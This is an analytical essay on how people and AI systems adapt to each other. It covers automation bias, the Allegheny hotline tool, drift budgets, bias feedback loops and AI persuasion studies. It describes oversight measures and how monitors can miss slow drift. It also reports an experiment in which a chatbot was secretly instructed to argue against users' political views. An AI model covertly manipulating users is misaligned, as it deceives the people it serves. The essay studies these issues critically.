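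Rejecting an AI's suggestions also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. When people who flagged an error also had to correct it, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus pay for accuracy made no consistent difference. A person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught errors more reliably, and enthusiasts relied on the suggestions too much. If a long run of good results turns sceptics into enthusiasts, they may catch fewer errors, but the experiment compared different people and didn't follow anyone through such a change.

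### The call screeners

A study of real decisions gives the view better support. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children. A call worker considers the score, the call and the county's records, then decides whether to have the family investigated. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. A technical fault, discovered some time after the launch, had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low.

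Nobody could ethically run such an experiment on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to find out whether the workers had followed the wrong scores. For 11,802 cases, they compared the score on the screen with the one a working tool would have shown.

The workers did use the tool. Before the launch, they sent for investigation 58 percent of the cases that a working tool would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they sent 71 percent. But they often went against scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The findings of the investigations mostly supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared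 with 15 percent of the other families in that score range.

Scores that were too high were a bigger problem. Of all cases labelled mandatory, the workers sent 66 percent for investigation, and they sent 57 percent of those wrongly given that label. Some of these investigations were still justified, because a phone call can warrant one whatever the score. But outside the highest-risk group, the workers showed little sign of correcting inflated scores. Such an error can put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

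The study counted a score as an error only if it differed from what the working model would have produced. But a correctly computed score can still be wrong about a child, and the study doesn't measure how often the workers caught that kind of mistake, which would be harder to spot. Many of the miscomputed scores were only slightly off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer likely reasons for the workers' success, though they couldn't test them separately. The workers could still look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they could compare the score with their own judgement.

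The study also bears on the claim that AI can influence people without their losing control. The hotline sent about 45 percent of cases for investigation both before and after the launch, but the tool changed which cases it sent. The share of investigations that led social workers to open a new case rose from 18 to 21 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the tool may have contributed to the rise. Still, the hotline workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations and apparently improved, and the workers kept rejecting many of the tool's errors.

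### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from individuals to institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which transformed society over decades, not to mean trivial. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for organisations to learn from its failures and decide how much to hand over to it.

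Their main evidence is the delay between inventing a method and using it where mistakes have serious consequences. In an earlier survey of about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, they found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that a complex model can pass its tests and fail in practice. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs used to develop it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

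Outside such fields, the evidence for slow adoption is dated. The essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) calls adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid". They still expect the reorganisation of work around the technology to be slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

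The 2025 essay also separates control from approving every output. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who must approve every AI action will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight, with many alternatives. An organisation can audit a system periodically, or monitor it and call in a person when something looks unusual. It can give the system access only to the data it needs and make its actions reversible. Automatic cut-offs can stop the system when it crosses a safety limit. Stock exchanges arranged such cut-offs for trading after the crash of May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. On this account, Anna's checking could weaken without the hospital losing control, as long as someone else audited the tool against patient outcomes.

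In response to Sam Altman's chess example, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human player can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. They argue that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction covers only acts against self-interest, so a system that was better than people at changing opinions or raising donations would not by itself refute it. The prediction also offers little protection against gradual deference, because a manager who follows an AI forecast believes that doing so serves her interests.

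The authors also expect market pressure to help, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which had a weaker safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that both the market and regulators were slow to react to social media. When a car hits a pedestrian, everyone can see whose car it was, but the harm done by a recommendation system is hard to trace. Co-adaptation looks more like social media in this respect, because if a thousand managers gradually become worse at forecasting, no single event will cost the vendor its licence.

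Critics also question the historical comparison. The essay *AI is not normal technology*, published on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that they will continue as those of earlier technologies did. Narayanan partly accepts this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he presented the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI systems that build better successors. He also reported that over about two years of new models, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that, for now, a general-purpose agent in a high-stakes job needs a person working with it.

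In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on AI's limits. Even if the technical barriers disappear, they write, "we can collectively choose to keep humans accountable" through norms, law and policy. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose job is to control the machine that does the lifting. They respond to the objection that paying people to supervise will cost too much by arguing that stories of badly supervised coding agents go viral because such carelessness is unusual. They acknowledge that good data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work is missing, so how unusual it is remains a guess.

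### What an effective refusal requires

All of these arguments depend on a refusal that works. A power to reject gives a person control over an AI error only if four conditions hold:

- The person notices that something may be wrong.
- She can judge whether it is.
- She is free to act on her judgement.
- Her refusal changes the outcome.

People correct an error only if all four conditions are met in turn, so the share of errors they correct is the product of the shares that pass each step. If 90 percent pass each step, people correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. If the share they notice falls to 30 percent and nothing else changes, they correct about 22 percent. Removing every obstacle to acting on their judgement would then raise the figure only to about 24 percent. A legal right to overrule the system therefore does little for people who have stopped noticing its errors.

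The child-welfare hotline shows that one condition can be met without another. Suppose a call comes in about a child at serious risk, and the fault makes the screen show a score of 12. The worker can notice the error because she hears the caller and can open the family's records. She couldn't detect it from the score alone. The call workers made up for many wrong scores, but they seem not to have realised that something was wrong with the tool. Each worker saw a case that deserved a visit, and nobody appears to have treated the overrides as a warning about the system.

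Her training helps her judge the case only up to a point. Nobody can know whether a child will come to harm next year, so even an expert may be confident and wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions about the future. Evidence that people reject forecasts too readily may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will check a diagnosis.

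The worker can also send a low-scoring case for investigation without anyone's approval. She needs approval to decline a mandatory investigation, and a busy worker might let a doubtful one go ahead to avoid asking. This requirement didn't stop corrections altogether, since workers did reject some inflated scores in the highest-risk group.

Her decision also changes the outcome for that one family, because a social worker visits them. But the same faulty model will score later calls until someone with authority over the software repairs it. The workers thus had real control over many individual cases but very little over the tool. If the county had retrained the tool on their decisions, as the fictional vendor did, their overrides might also have improved later scores.

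### Single refusals and long relationships

People who hold the erosion view reply that the freedom to ignore one answer is weak evidence of control over a long relationship. A user may follow a larger share of an assistant's answers every year, as in Oberman's model, and still be able to reject the next one. Leaving also becomes harder, because after three years the assistant has information about the user's projects and habits that a new one would lack.

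Defenders answer that a long relationship also gives her more chances to notice the system's errors. If an assistant is wrong one time in ten and its errors always come to light, the chance that she sees no failure in 20 answers is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. The aversion experiments suggest that a few visible failures can lead people to reject a system, even one that performs better than they do. An employer or a regulator can also measure the assistant's errors after she has stopped looking.

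This answer depends on how good the feedback is. If only one error in ten comes to light, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 answers rises to about 82 percent, and a long relationship can leave her more confident without making her better informed. Outside checks could supply the missing feedback if someone pays for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI failures instead of restricting which models companies may release. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in such resilience.

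The answer also depends on people having their own standard to compare the system with. The hotline's call workers had one because they had done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who start after a tool is introduced will also reject its errors, and eventually all workers will be in that group.

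## The view that mutual adaptation can be designed to stay within limits

Other researchers accept that people will change as they use AI and want designers to plan for it. They think one-way alignment, in which developers treat people's preferences as fixed and train the AI to conform to them, is neither possible nor desirable.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that developers can't align an AI system with a fixed set of preferences, because preferences change. It collects evidence from psychology and economics that people often work out what they want while they are choosing. In one experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the matching death rate. A developer who asks people what they prefer is therefore already influencing the answer, and an assistant that talks to them every day can influence it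 much more. If developers count only satisfied preferences, they can't distinguish an assistant that serves its users from one that has changed what its users want.

The argument against wanting one-way alignment is that people would miss the chance to learn from machines. Li and Song give the example of a chess grandmaster and an engine that learn from each other's strengths. The Go players who improved after AlphaGo are a better example, because Altman cites chess as a game in which the human partner now only makes the play worse. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that AI should complement people instead of imitating them, and that researchers should study how both change as they work together.

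### Alignment in both directions

*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 400 papers and divides alignment into two directions. Aligning AI with humans means building people's values into a system. Aligning humans with AI means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. Much of this second direction would strengthen people's position, such as auditing systems in use and learning when not to adopt one. It also includes adjusting people's trust and habits to the system, and the framework does not specify when such adjustment would become excessive.

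The paper lists "safeguarding co-adaptation" as one challenge for future research. As AI systems become more autonomous, the steps they take toward a goal may harm people even if the goal is acceptable. The paper therefore recommends that developers break a system's goal into intermediate actions that people can understand and halt. It also recommends that people practise on simulated failures, with quick feedback, and use dashboards that alert them to unusual behaviour. Since nobody can watch every system, it calls for automatic monitors that learn how an AI normally behaves and flag departures from that behaviour.

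Such a monitor could miss slow change. Suppose the fictional hospital installed one that updated its baseline for the triage tool each month. The tool's tendency to give older evening patients a 4 grew a little with every retraining, so each month would have looked much like the last. A monitor that always compared the tool with its month 1 behavior would have detected the change, but it would also have flagged the tool's improvements.

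There is little research on how people and AI change together. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. In 23 of the works neither side adapted, and only 11 followed the interaction beyond a single episode. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists experiments with real people, such as a 2016 study of mutual adaptation with a robot in a table-carrying task, which had 69 participants. But that task is very different from relying on a tool at work for nine months.

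Moghaddam and Alipour propose treating every update to an adaptive system as provisional. The developer would run the new version in the background alongside the old one, release it only if it passed a test, and keep the ability to switch back. They illustrate this with an imaginary factory aisle that workers share with robots. A worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches may have learned that the robot is reliable or may have become careless, and an observer can tell which only when the robot does something unusual. The factory can undo the robot's last update but cannot reverse the worker's habit in the same way.

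### AI as part of the self

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, go further and reject the view that AI is a separate thing people control from outside, mainly because AI influences a person before she begins to deliberate. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Some theorists now add a "System 0", in which AI filters and arranges the information that both use. An overseer who checks only the AI's final recommendation misses this influence, because the AI may also have selected the facts she checks it against.

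They conclude that the person and the AI should be aligned as a pair, through what they call co-regulation, in which each keeps the other within bounds. People would keep responsibility for goals, value judgements and interpretation, while the AI would find patterns and combine large amounts of information. In their view, the danger comes from "unstructured delegation", where nobody has decided which judgements stay with the person. A chatbot, unlike a search engine, searches, compares and summarises in one step, so the user receives an explanation but may have no way to check it.

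Gutoreva and colleagues usefully explain where ordinary checking falls short, but their remedy is less new than it sounds. They want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and show a range of sources. Someone outside the human-AI pair would have to impose these requirements, so co-regulation still depends on the external constraint it is supposed to replace. And if AI shapes its users' attention as deeply as Gutoreva and colleagues think, people who don't use the system should do part of the checking. They describe System 0 as a theoretical proposal and say their framework has not been directly validated.

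It does suggest ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled, such as how much information one's decisions carry about the other's. But such a measure, like the triage tool's acceptance rate, could be the same whether a nurse was learning from the tool or just copying it.

### A budget for drift

Li and Song turn the idea of limited mutual adaptation into a training procedure. They tested it mainly on a navigation game, in which an AI must cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles on 20 to 30 percent of its squares. The AI sees only a three-by-three block. Its partner, who plays the human's part, sees the whole map and guides it with compass directions, numbers and a few other signals. The AI can reply with requests and proposals. The pair earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step and 5 for each collision. Messages also carry a small penalty, so the pair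 does best with short, useful ones.

Training works as follows:

1. Each partner starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The AI's policy chooses moves, and the partner's policy also chooses which signals to send.
2. A further network, the protocol generator, learns what the AI should send. It takes in the state of the game, the AI's uncertainty and its recent errors, and selects a code that determines the message. If a code tends to lead to good results in some situation, training makes it likelier there, so the pair can develop signals that nobody programmed.
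3. Two more networks assist. One, the mapper, translates the partner's internal representation of the game into the AI's, and training penalises the mismatch. The other, the instructor, gives occasional guidance, and each intervention carries a cost.
4. After each batch of games, training adjusts both policies to score more points. It subtracts a penalty if either policy has moved further from its starting version than its budget allows.

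The procedure measures this movement with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which expresses how far a new set of probabilities differs from an old one. For each option, one divides the new probability by the old and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy chooses each option:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(i) · ln(new(i) / old(i))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy scores zero.

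A driver who uses the motorway and the coast road equally often might, after some months with a navigation assistant, take the motorway 70 percent of the time. This change is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08 nats. A move to 80 percent would be about 0.19 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats permits the first change and penalises the second, with the limit reached at about 72 percent.

The penalty is the excess over the budget, here about 0.09, multiplied by a weight. The weight rises after every round in which the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. A policy can therefore exceed its budget for a while if doing so earns enough points, but the same excess brings a larger penalty each round.

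### What the experiment found

With the full method, the pair reached the goal in 85.5 percent of games and took 53.8 steps on average. With a version in which only the AI adapted, the figures were 70.3 percent and 59.7 steps. But the one-way version also lacked the protocol generator, the mapper and the instructor. Any of these could have produced the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show what mutual adaptation or the budgets contributed.

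Li and Song also report that mutual adaptation improved safety, with 23 percent more robustness under unfamiliar conditions. Their safety score combines reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and having well-calibrated confidence. It doesn't measure whether the partner could refuse the AI's proposals or stop it.

The "human" in these games was a neural network with built-in imperfections, such as a 5 percent chance of sending the wrong signal. No game lasted more than 80 steps, and long-term effects remain unexplored, according to the paper. The experiment therefore can't show whether a budget would restrain the slow changes that the erosion view predicts.

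Another set of results casts doubt on the 85.5 percent success rate. To find out which features mattered, Li and Song tested 15 variants of the system, changing, for example, the size of a network or the strictness of the budgets. The best variants reached the goal in 15.6 percent of games and the worst in 3.1 percent. It would be surprising if so many modest changes, including some that should help, each reduced success that much. The appendix gives the same environment and time limit for these tests as for the main experiment, and it contains no explanation for the gap.

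The reported success rates also don't fit the number of games described. The appendix describes five runs of 100 games for each variant, but every success rate in its main column is a multiple of 1/32, which 500 games would not normally produce. The 85.5 percent figure deserves little weight until someone explains these discrepancies or repeats the experiment.

Among the variants, loose budgets led to success in 15.6 percent of games and tight budgets in 6.3 percent. If each variant played 32 games, those percentages represent five successes and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives no numerical size for either budget.

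A better reason to expect pressure to loosen the limit is that a tighter budget only removes options, so the best possible score under it can match but never exceed the best score under a looser one. A developer who competes on performance therefore always has some reason to loosen the budget and never a performance reason to tighten it. Training doesn't always find the best policy, though, so a tight budget may sometimes help in practice. Raheja and Pochhi (2025), who also want humans and AI to evolve together, warn in *The Alignment Trilemma* that conflicts between keeping a system aligned and preserving its capabilities can set off cycles of drift.

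### Applying a budget to a real person

Because the partner was software, the training procedure could calculate how far the network had moved and adjust it to stay within a budget. Nobody can adjust Anna, the triage nurse, in this way. If her habits move too far, the hospital can only change something around her, such as the tool or her working conditions, and it can use a budget at most to decide when to act.

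The vendor could still limit how far the AI drifts. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a chatbot for straying from its starting version. But even an AI that stays the same can change its users. For example, a driver may forget the roads after years of using an unchanged navigation program.

Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting the AI's influence on the person instead. Their "bounded influence" sets a total budget for how far a system may shift someone's preferences and caps each step. The system would then try to be as helpful as possible within both limits. This restricts the party that a developer can train. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from what people say and do, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. An assistant could therefore exceed its budget just by misjudging its user's preferences.

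Capping each step does not limit the total change, and adding up the steps can understate it. Suppose the driver moves from 50 to 80 percent motorway one percentage point at a time. No step exceeds about 0.0003 nats, and all 30 add up to only 0.007, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Measured directly from the original 50 percent, the move is 0.19 nats. Whoever enforces the budget therefore needs a record of how the person behaved at the start.

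The measured change depends on the chosen starting point. If the vendor starts measuring when the driver is already at 80 percent, a move to 90 percent measures about 0.04 nats, well within the budget. Measured from 50 percent, it would be 0.37 nats. A vendor that reset the starting point with every new version could lead its users almost anywhere without exceeding the budget.

But a trainee nurse ought to change a great deal in her first year, so the oldest starting point isn't always the right baseline. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as a gradual shift from a baseline to a state that would not typically arise without the interaction. By that definition, the hospital should compare the trainee with what she would have become without the tool. It can't observe that, but it could estimate it from similar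 trainees who work unaided.

Two other standards don't require choosing a distance, but each has its own problem. Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier proposal to allow only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes this test, and they expect the rule would often lead the system to do nothing. They propose instead, as one constraint among several, that people should endorse the outcome under the preferences they end up with. A system could pass this test easily if it had changed those preferences enough, so the test also needs a limit on influence.

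Someone must also choose the size of the budget, and Li and Song leave the appropriate limits on AI's influence to wider debate. The amount of change is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. A smoker who asks an assistant for help quitting wants a drastic change in her behaviour, and a budget tight enough to block most manipulation might block that too. The change is acceptable because she asked for it and can still change her mind, but a measure of distance includes neither fact. In the driver's case, moving from 50 percent motorway to 30 percent counts as much as moving to 70 percent, whichever road is better. Oberman's cap is at least more specific, because it limits the person's reliance on the adviser.

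The distance can also be small when the loss is serious, because refusals are often rare. Anna accepted 88 percent of the tool's suggestions in month 1 and 97.5 percent in month 9. That change is a distance of about 0.06 nats, within a budget of 0.1. Someone who rejects 9 percent of suggestions could stop rejecting any and stay within the same budget.

The hospital would get a different result if it looked only at the wrong suggestions. Anna caught 80 percent of these in month 1 and a third in month 9, a change of about 0.51 nats, five times the budget of 0.1. To calculate this, the hospital would need the patient outcomes missing from its log. If it had them, it would do better to set a minimum share of errors that nurses must catch, because a drift budget would also penalise Anna for improving from 80 percent to 99.

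## Do people's decisions move toward what the AI favours?

People's decisions tend to move toward an AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong, but the size of the shift varies widely. In one experiment, people took on most of an AI's bias in a single session. In another, a chatbot inserted arguments into people's conversations for eight weeks and barely changed their opinions. Much of the difference comes from how often the AI gives its view on the decision being made.

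### A bias that passes from people to an AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad.

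The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. They were right only 63 percent of the time, so the faces were of limited help in predicting their answers, and the network could make fewer errors by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial answers. A network trained on accurate answers with a 3-point lean toward "sad" reproduced the 3-point lean, while one trained on random answers with the same lean classified every set as sad. In the fictional hospital, nurses' ratings would be least consistent for borderline patients, so retraining would most easily turn a slight lean into a rule for those patients.

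Next, 50 new people judged faces without the network and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For each of the next 300 sets of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then switch. When the two answers differed, they switched 33 percent of the time. Their first answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. On average, they now answered "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread).

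Glickman and Sharot also ran the procedure with people in place of the network. The second group studied the first group's answers and leaned toward "more sad" about as much as the first group had. The third group saw the second group's answers and picked up no measurable bias. In two further versions, they swapped the labels, so that people believed the network's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI.

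| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | "More sad", first to last block | Switched when the other disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| Humans | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| Humans | Human | no rise (average 51.5%) | 11% |

Believing that an answer came from an AI made people two to three times as likely to switch to it. Switching wasn't necessarily careless, because the network was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it. But the network also preserved a beginner's mistake. In the first group, the lean was strongest in the early sets and mostly faded with practice. The new users had also lost theirs before they started using the network, which brought it back.

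In one pass through the feedback loop, a 3-point lean grew to 6 points, and to 11 by the last block. Another network trained on these users' answers would start with a larger bias. Glickman and Sharot did not train one, so their experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing.

Accurate AI made people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm overestimated by 25 percentage points, and after 30 rounds with it, people's own overestimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Another was always correct, and people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects grew in longer follow-up experiments that each used only one algorithm. The biased and accurate algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them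 more.

The researchers also tested the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. Before and after seeing these pictures, one hundred people looked at six photographs and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before and 38 percent after, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change in this way.

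### Keeping an AI's mistakes after it is gone

Glickman and Sharot left open how long such a bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had already examined what happens when the AI is removed. Participants played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and a simple rule, such as "more dark than light means diseased", gave the right answer. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten that had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

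Among 169 students, those with the AI misjudged 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In a second experiment, 199 people then judged 25 more samples without the AI. Those who had used it earlier still misjudged about 18 percent of the 40/60 samples, compared with about 5 percent for those who had not. The former users also applied the AI's mistake to five samples they had never seen, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. They placed 2.9 of the five in the category that the AI's error suggested, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

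A third experiment, with 197 people, found that working alone first did not protect them. People who started alone misjudged 7 percent of the 40/60 samples before the AI's labels appeared and 37 percent after. People who started with the AI misjudged 37 percent while it was on and 33 percent after it was switched off. Four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

This result is some evidence against the view that people keep the power to reject the AI's output. The child-welfare call workers corrected many wrong scores, apparently because they had learned the job without the tool. The people in this study also knew the rule and had practised without the AI. But they had practised on only 40 samples, none was a clinician, and the unaided phase came right after the assisted one. Vicente and Matute think people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have needed time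 to start looking carefully again. In the second experiment the error rate halved once the AI was gone, which suggests part of the effect would have worn off.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same task and a total of 616 people. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time took on less of its bias than people who learned that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

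### Predictions and words

An AI can also influence people without giving any advice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are fixed before she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking Box B alone. But if she thinks the AI can foresee her choice, she may expect Box B to hold $3 only if she doesn't take Box A.

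In the larger of two experiments with these boxes, with 601 participants, 15 percent took only Box B when a random device had filled it. When people thought an AI had filled it based on a prediction, 42 to 45 percent took only that box, though no AI had predicted anything. Across both experiments, belief in the AI's prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. In imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI (37 percent against 27, and 11 with no prediction), so any predictor that people believe in can have this effect.

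In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The supposed AI always predicted that half of them would take both boxes and that the other half would take one. The accuracy of these predictions rose from 51 to 59 percent because people's choices moved toward them. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but there is a simpler explanation for much of it. The rise came mainly from the people predicted to take both boxes, for whom Box B was always empty. They earned a dollar by taking both boxes and nothing by taking Box B alone, so they had good reason to learn to take both.

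The 31 percent of this group who still took only the empty box in the last round are harder to explain. Naito and Shirado compare them with the 15 percent who made the same choice with a random device in the earlier experiment, but those people played only once, and nobody played five rounds with a random device. The paper's title also goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured choices between two options, and the narrowing of "futures" is an interpretation of those choices.

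Outside the laboratory, AI seems to have changed how people talk. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release, according to Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*. Speakers increasingly used words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that AI caused the change, and some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write.

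The same article also describes people changing their behaviour to try to move an AI toward their own values. In a bargaining game where one player can refuse a split of money and leave both with nothing, people refused unfair offers more often when they thought their choices would train an AI. They wanted to teach it fairness, and they kept refusing such offers when no AI was involved.

### Why one conversation outdid eight weeks

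The persuasion experiments best show what limits an AI's influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

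The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it relates to work and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people in the covert group never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people who had more of these conversations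 did not change their minds more. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

Timing also matters, because the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument in the 24 hours before those questions, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that covert arguments have an effect that soon fades.

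*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on open persuasion, with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. AI shifted ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, whom the researchers had paid to prepare. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

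This advantage came mostly from the AI's speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

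So AI is very persuasive when someone discusses one subject with it for a quarter of an hour, but people seldom do that with politics. This is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly trying to tilt an election through its chatbot. It applies less to decision aids, because they comment on every case. Anna sees a number for each patient without having to raise the subject, just as Glickman and Sharot's participants saw an answer for each set of faces. The covert group in the field experiment also had an assistant that was ordinary on every other subject. An AI that leaned the same way on many subjects would have far more chances to influence people, although auditors would also have more chances to notice.

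The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by about 0.11). This is only weak support for the view that people withdraw from a system that pushes them, because the covert group used the chatbot about as much as the others did during the eight weeks and trusted it no less.

### What professional Go players took from AI

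Professional Go is the clearest case of people adopting AI-preferred strategies in real life, because complete game records exist and superhuman programs arrived at a known time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

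After AlphaGo, players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Moves that departed from those sequences had usually been worse than familiar ones, but this difference almost disappeared.

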